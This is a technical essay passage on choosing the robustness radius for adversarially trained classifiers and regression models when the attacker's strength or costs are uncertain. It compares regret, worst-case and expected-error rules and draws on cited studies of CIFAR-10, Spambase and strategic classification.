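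These figures assume that the attacker changes every input. The best training radius is smaller when fewer inputs are attacked. With unlimited data and 10% of inputs attacked, it was only 0.07 for the same attacker. If data is also scarce, which favors a larger radius, simulating attacks on held-out data is the practical way to find the balance.

Linear classifiers behave similarly. In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) calculate the accuracy of robust training on two classes of normally distributed data when the number of data points grows in proportion to the number of features. They find that the best training radius generally differs from the attacker's, and that the difference depends on the amount of data per feature and on the norm.

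In one example, they fix the attacker's radius at 0.3, in units that depend on the distance between the classes. The best training radius falls as the data per feature increase. (Their text describes this example as $\ell_\infty$ changes, while the caption of the plot says $\ell_1$.)

They also consider the case with no attacker, where the best radius is the one with the highest clean accuracy. Under $\ell_\infty$ changes, the best radius has to be large enough that no linear boundary can classify every training point correctly under attack. At smaller radii, robust training lowers clean accuracy. Under $\ell_2$ changes, robust training doesn't affect clean accuracy while such a boundary exists, and improves it at larger radii. So a rule such as "add 20% to the attacker's radius" can't be right in general.

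### Older tests on image classifiers

Two studies, from 2020 and 2022, trained neural networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs with larger radii. Radii are again $\ell_\infty$ limits in units of 1/255 of the pixel range.

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a standard network, ResNet-18, at every whole-number radius from 0 to 12 and attacked each version at several radii. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

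| Training radius | Clean | Attack radius 2 | Attack radius 4 | Attack radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6 | 18.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 88.8 | 77.9 | 56.4 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 88.1 | 79.1 | 65.5 | 36.2 |
| 8 | 84.6 | 76.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 12 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 65.2 | 52.5 |

Here overestimating is the safer mistake. Against attacks of radius 4, training at radius 2 does 9 percentage points worse than training at 4, while training at 8 does 3 points better. But a very large overestimate hurts performance. Against attacks of radius 2, the network trained at 12 does 7 points worse than the one trained at 2.

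Sridhar and colleagues recommend "overdesigning", which means raising the training radius above the attacker's until the error on validation data starts to increase. The exact stopping point matters little. For attacks of radius 6, their main text, appendix and table of results point to three different best radii (11, 9 and 10), but accuracy at these radii differs by less than half a point.

The first row of the table isn't a fair baseline for clean accuracy, because the undefended network trained for 50 passes through the data and the robust ones for 200. The other accuracies were measured against a fairly simple attack, a 20-step search for a harmful change, so a stronger attack could lower them.

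Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, used stronger attacks and found smaller gains. Under attacks of radius 8, accuracy was 50.8% with training at radius 8, 51.7% at 8.8 and 51.8% at 9.6. The 50.8% figure is an average over ten networks, with a spread of about 0.2 points, so the improvement is probably real, though small.

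When Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 extra images to the training data, the gain from training at a radius of 9.6 instead of 8 shrank from 1.0 point to 0.4. This fits the Gaussian calculation, in which the best training radius approaches the attacker's as the training set grows, although two comparisons can't establish a trend.

The larger radius also lowered clean accuracy, by 1.3 points without the extra images and 1.5 points with them. By the same break-even calculation as before, training at 9.6 improves average accuracy only if attackers change more than about 55% of the images in the smaller data set, and more than about 80% in the larger one.

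## Choosing one model for a range of possible attackers

Often a defender knows only that the attacker's radius lies between two values, or that some values are more likely than others. The defender can then choose a model by one of three common rules. Under the strongest-attacker rule, the defender picks the model with the smallest error against the largest radius in the range. Under the expected-error rule, the defender assigns a probability to each possible attacker and picks the model with the smallest average error. Under the regret rule, the defender calculates how much larger each model's error is than that of the best model for each possible attacker, then picks the model whose largest difference is smallest.

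### The rules on the same numbers

Take the Gaussian case again. Suppose the real radius is 0, 0.25 or 0.5, and the defender chooses among the models fitted for those three radii. Subtracting the best error in each row of the earlier table gives the regrets (rounded after subtracting):

| Real radius $\varepsilon$ | $\hat\varepsilon = 0$ | $\hat\varepsilon = 0.25$ | $\hat\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
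| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Largest error | 2.05 | 1.84 | 1.76 |

The strongest-attacker rule gives 0.5 and the regret rule gives 0.25. Moving from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the error against the strongest attacker by 0.08 and lowers the error when nobody attacks by 0.18.

The strongest-attacker rule is ordinary robust regression with the radius set to the top of the range. A stronger attacker raises every model's error (except the zero model's), so the rest of the range doesn't affect the choice. This makes sense for a defender who must keep the error below some limit whatever happens, but for anyone else it ignores useful information about weaker attackers.

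The defender can train at any radius, not just one of three. In the Gaussian case, a model's regret grows as the real radius moves away from its training radius in either direction, so its largest regret is always at one end of the range. The model that minimizes this largest regret has equal regret at both ends. For a range from 0 to 0.5, its training radius is 0.28 and its regret at each end is 0.06.

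Both rules depend on where the range stops. If the defender extends it to 1, the strongest-attacker rule picks the zero model, which has a regret of 1.00 when nobody attacks. The regret rule picks a radius of 0.56, which keeps 44% of the coefficients and has a largest regret of 0.31. If the range extends to 2, the regret rule keeps only 20%. Overstating the upper limit to be safe does less harm under the regret rule than under the strongest-attacker rule, but it still does some.

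### How the probabilities move the choice

Here are the expected errors of the same three models under different beliefs:

| Probabilities of radius 0, 0.25 and 0.5 | $\hat\varepsilon = 0$ | $\hat\varepsilon = 0.25$ | $\hat\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.31 |
| One third each | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 1.88 | 1.72 | 1.68 |

If the attacker's strength can only be 0 or 0.5, the ordinary model is best when the probability of 0.5 is below 19%, the middle model is best between 19% and 70%, and the full-radius model is best above 70%. A defender with only a vague idea of the probabilities will therefore often choose the middle model.

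Averaging the formula for adversarial error over the possible radii gives

$$S + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]\,\|\theta\|^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]\,\|\theta\|\sqrt S ,$$

where $S$ is clean error. So the defender needs only two numbers from the whole distribution, the mean radius and the mean squared radius. With one third on each of the three radii, the best training radius is again about 0.28.

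The squared term makes the rule sensitive to unlikely but very strong attackers. A 5% chance of a radius of 2, with no attack otherwise, gives nearly the same model as a radius known to be 0.25 (both keep 78% of the coefficients). A 5% chance of a radius of 0.5 gives a model that keeps 97%. People are bad at estimating small probabilities, and the model here depends mostly on the 5% estimate. If the attacker stops at a target, the damage is limited and the problem is milder.

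A 10% chance that attackers change every input has the same expected effect as certainty that they change 10% of the inputs, so the compromises worked out earlier for a given attack share $q$ apply to both. The risks differ, though, because in the first case the defender faces either no attack or a complete one, and can find out which and refit the model.

### A game against an attacker with unknown costs

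The Bayesian regression game of Großhans and colleagues applies the expected-error idea to an attacker who pays for changes. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, restate the game and extend it to other error measures. The attacker gives each data point a weight $c_i$ and chooses the changed inputs $x_i'$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,(x_i'^\top\theta - z_i)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i'-x_i\|^2 .$$

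Dividing by $c_i$ turns this into the familiar attacker with cost coefficient $\lambda_i = 1/c_i$. The attacker knows the weights, but the defender has only a prior (a probability distribution) over them and minimizes the expected squared error under attack plus a ridge penalty.

Replacing the distribution of $\lambda$ with an average can badly misestimate the expected error. Suppose the producer wants a 9 for a wine that scores 5, the model has $\|\theta\| = 1$, and $\lambda$ is equally likely to be 0.25 or 5.75. The producer moves the score by 3.2 or by 0.59, so the expected squared error is 5.3. From the same distribution, a defender who uses the average $\lambda$, which is 3, expects a squared error of 1, while a defender who averages the weights $1/\lambda$ expects 7.3.

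In a Bayesian equilibrium, the defender's coefficients are the best response to the attacker's whole plan (a set of changes for every possible value of the weights), and each set of changes is the best response to the coefficients. Großhans and colleagues assume that every weight has a finite mean. This rules out, for example, a belief that $\lambda$ is equally likely anywhere between 0 and 1, because $1/\lambda$ then has an infinite mean.

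Guo and colleagues show that a unique equilibrium exists if both players choose from closed, bounded and convex sets and the game satisfies "strict monotonicity". Roughly, this means that each player's cost must curve upwards strongly enough in that player's own choice to outweigh the players' effect on each other. The uniqueness theorem of Großhans and colleagues is the special case with squared errors. In that case, the condition can hold only in a limited region, because the players' effect on each other dominates when coefficients and inputs are both large.

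All this describes players who move at the same time. An attacker who sees the finished model moves second, and a defender who knows that should choose the coefficients with the reaction in mind:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_\lambda\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl((1-w_i)\hat y_i + w_i z_i - y_i\bigr)^2\Bigr] + \text{penalty}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\lambda_i+\|\theta\|^2}.$$

Guo and colleagues solve this problem, with a weight on each error, by drawing random costs from the prior and adjusting the coefficients step by step. The result is the solution for a defender who commits first, although they present it as the Bayesian equilibrium. For example, with one file ($x = 1$, $y = 1$, target 0), $\lambda = 1$ and a penalty of $\theta^2$, the equilibrium coefficient is 0.49, while the best coefficient to commit to is 0.40. After the attacker responds, the defender's total loss is 0.61 with the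 equilibrium coefficient and 0.59 with the other. For evasion attacks on a published model, the problem of a defender who commits first is the more useful one to solve.

They tested it on Spambase, which has 4,601 emails labelled 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. In each of ten runs, they drew 500 emails for training and 500 for testing, and transformed the test emails using 500 random draws of the attacker's weights. They compared their method with the original algorithm of Großhans and colleagues, a Nash equilibrium that fixes the weights at their mean, and ridge regression. Their method had the lowest error. The Nash and ridge models did reasonably well when the prior variance was small and badly when it was large, as one would expect if their errors come from ignoring that variance.

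I would not read too much into the comparison with ridge.

The defender's ridge penalty in the game has a weight of 10 in the ridge baseline's units, while the baseline could choose only among 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Some of the defender's advantage may come from the heavier penalty alone. The simulated attackers also drew their weights from the same prior that the defender used, so the experiment measures the value of a correct prior but doesn't test how well the defender does with a wrong one.

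### When the model answers yes or no

In classification, misjudging the attacker's costs can do far more damage. The coin-flip result of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld mentioned earlier is the $p = 1/2$ case of their Theorem 3.1, which covers any $p$ up to one half. In that theorem, a classifier that is perfect under one cost function has an error rate of $p$ under a second, and a classifier that is perfect under the second has an error rate of $1-p$ under the first.

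Wine medals illustrate the construction. Good wines score 5.1 and bad ones 4.9, and every producer can raise a score by up to 1 and will do so if that wins a medal. A threshold of 6 then separates the wines perfectly, because good ones can reach 6.1 and bad ones only 5.9. If producers can actually raise scores by 1.5, every bad wine also gets a medal. If the defender expects 1.5 and sets the threshold at 6.5, but producers can manage only 1, no good wine gets one. Even a tiny error in the assumed limit can cause these failures if the two groups' scores are close enough together.

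Squared error has no such jump. If a defender expects scores to rise by 1 and subtracts 1, but they rise by 1.5, the squared error is only 0.25.

Misjudging how far people can move also adds less error on most data sets than on the one in the theorem. In Theorem 3.2, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld calculate the added error for two normally distributed classes. If the centre of each class is two standard deviations from the boundary, misjudging the distance by 0.1 standard deviations adds about 0.05 percentage points to the error rate, and misjudging it by a full standard deviation adds 5.7 points. The risk is greatest when some features are very easy to change. If the cost is proportional to the squared change, mistaking a cost coefficient of 0.04 for 0.01 doubles the distance the defender expects people to move, while mistaking 1.03 for 1 barely changes it.

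The medal example also shows that assuming features are easy to change isn't always safe. Some people who deserve a yes can get one only by changing their features, and a threshold that is too strict excludes them. The earlier argument that a model that is robust when changes are easy is also robust when they are hard applies when every change is hostile.

### Planning for a whole set of costs

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, proposed choosing the classifier with the smallest worst-case loss over a set of costs around the defender's best estimate. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld develop this into a method with guarantees. The defender gives an interval for the cost of each feature. With labels $y = \pm1$, the loss on one input is

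$$\max\{0,\ 1 - y\,(x^\top\theta + \kappa)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is the most by which anybody can afford to raise their score. It equals the longest affordable change times the dual norm of the coefficients, with cheap features weighing more. The costs enter the loss only through $\kappa$, so the search for the worst costs is a search over one number, however many features there are.

This loss isn't convex in the coefficients, because a larger $\kappa$ lowers the loss on people whose correct label is yes. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add a penalty $\mu\kappa$ and prove that the problem is convex once $\mu$ is at least the share of such people in the data. An ordinary $\ell_2$ penalty would have to be much larger, and would grow without limit as the lowest cost of changing a feature fell. They also bound the resulting classifier's worst error rate over all costs in the set, with a margin that shrinks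 as $1/\sqrt n$ in the number of data points $n$.

The penalty has a side effect that they don't discuss. Raising $\kappa$ by a small amount lowers the average loss by at most that amount times the share of people who deserve a yes, and raises the penalty by at least as much. The penalized loss therefore never falls as $\kappa$ grows, and the worst costs in the set are always the lowest ones for every feature. The minimax problem reduces to fitting a classifier for a single, maximally cautious guess, the approach Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn can fail. Their bound on the error rate still holds, but the classifier may reject many people who deserve a yes.

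### Why there may be no strongest attacker

Attackers can be ranked from weak to strong when they differ only in one radius or one $\lambda$, but they may not be when each feature has its own penalty for being changed. Suppose the attacker in the toy PDF example can change either script code or embedded objects by up to 0.5, but not both, and the defender doesn't know which. The attacker who can change script code is the dangerous one if the model uses only script code, but is harmless if the model uses only embedded objects.

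Giving each feature its own interval hides the problem by adding an attacker who can change both features at once, whom nobody expects. The table compares three models, with true coefficients $(0.6, 0.8)$ and noise variance 0.25 as before:

| Model | Coefficients | Clean error | Error against the worse of the two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.25 | 0.73 |
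| Fitted for either attacker | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Fitted for both features changing at once | (0.28, 0.48) | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The model fitted for the imaginary attacker does worse than no defense, even against the worse of the two real attackers. The model in the middle row is the same as the one fitted for an $\ell_1$ limit of 0.5, because the most either real attacker can shift the prediction is half the larger coefficient. In general, the defender should list the plausible attackers and minimize the largest error over the list. For linear models with squared error and a fixed limit for each attacker, this problem is convex because the maximum of convex functions is convex.

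### If the real attacker lies outside the set

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove no results for a real cost function outside the chosen set. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the guarantee weakens gradually under suitable smoothness assumptions. Some such assumption is necessary because the set may contain only one cost function, and Theorem 3.1 shows that the error can jump in that case.

For robust regression with a fixed radius, a gradual guarantee takes one line. Let $A_\varepsilon$ be the model's adversarial error at radius $\varepsilon$. If the real radius $\varepsilon$ exceeds the assumed $\hat\varepsilon$, the triangle inequality gives

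$$\sqrt{A_\varepsilon} \le \sqrt{A_{\hat\varepsilon}} + (\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon)\,\|\theta\|_* .$$

In the Gaussian case, a model fitted for 0.5 keeps its error below 2.52 against a radius of 1, by this bound. (The exact error is 2.42.)

### When the model changes the costs

The defender's own choices can also make a range of costs outdated. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of universities that stopped requiring admission tests during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell in later years, while applicants spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities.

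Their model has two stages. In the first, the defender knows today's costs and chooses a classifier, and that choice determines which costs could arise next. In the second, the defender sees the new costs and chooses another classifier. The first classifier should minimize today's loss plus the worst loss that could follow.

In experiments on synthetic data and on data built from college admission statistics, the defender who took this effect into account accepted a somewhat worse result in the first stage to get a better one in the second. This lowered total loss, partly because the first classifier changed later costs in a way that made gaming harder. The method needs a model of how costs respond to the classifier, and Alhanouti and colleagues acknowledge that real responses may fit the required mathematical form only approximately.

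### Learning from observed attacks

Most defenders can revise their first guess about an attacker's strength. In The Register's *Boffins use HOT maths MODELS to predict spam of the future* (2013), the spam-filtering specialist Martijn Grooten responded to a game-theoretic spam filter by objecting that real filters keep adapting to the mail they receive, to spam traps and to user reports, usually without human involvement.

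If the defender eventually learns the true values, they can use the model's average squared error to estimate the attacker's real radius. In the Gaussian case, the model fitted for a radius of 0.25 has an expected squared error of 1.05, 1.41 or 1.84 when the real radius is 0, 0.25 or 0.5, respectively. With 100 inputs, the average has a standard error of 0.15 to 0.19, so the expected errors for neighbouring radii are about two standard errors apart. A few hundred inputs are enough to distinguish them well.

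An error of 1.41 could also mean that attackers change 45% of the inputs with a radius of 0.5. This hardly affects the next model, because the best one keeps 78% of the coefficients in the first case and 76% in the second.

The defender learns less from a single attack. Suppose the wine producer's $\lambda$ is equally likely to be 3 or 1, which would change the score by 1 or 2 respectively, and the defender estimates the change with a standard error of 1. An estimate of 1.8 raises the probability of the stronger attacker from 50% to 57%. Ten independent estimates averaging 1.8 raise it to 95%.

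Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld list several methods that learn people's responses over repeated deployments, including one in which each person has a different unknown radius. These methods limit the total number of mistakes or the long-run regret, but any single round may go badly. They are therefore poorly suited to cases where one bad round does serious harm or the defender can deploy only once.

An attacker may also use less than its full strength. *Playing to Learn Better* (2020) studies repeated play between a classifier and an attacker who chooses among perturbations of increasing strength. The defender can't observe the strength, so it keeps beliefs about which type of attacker produced each input.

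In the Gaussian case, an attacker can sometimes gain by staying idle until the defender switches to a less robust model. Suppose an attacker with a radius of 0.5 wants to cause the largest possible error and faces the model fitted for 0.5. The attacker gives up 0.53 of error for each input left alone. If the defender then switches to ordinary least squares, each attack causes 0.29 more error than before. To gain overall, the attacker must change at least 1.8 inputs before the defender refits the model for every input left alone earlier. A defender who quickly notices attacks removes most of the incentive to stay idle.

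A quiet period is thus weak evidence that strong attackers have left. The defender can assign them a lower probability but should keep the top of the range the same. If attacks suddenly return to full strength, a defender using the regret rule's model for radii from 0 to 0.5 has a loss only 0.06 above the best model's, compared with 0.29 above for a defender who has gone back to ordinary least squares.
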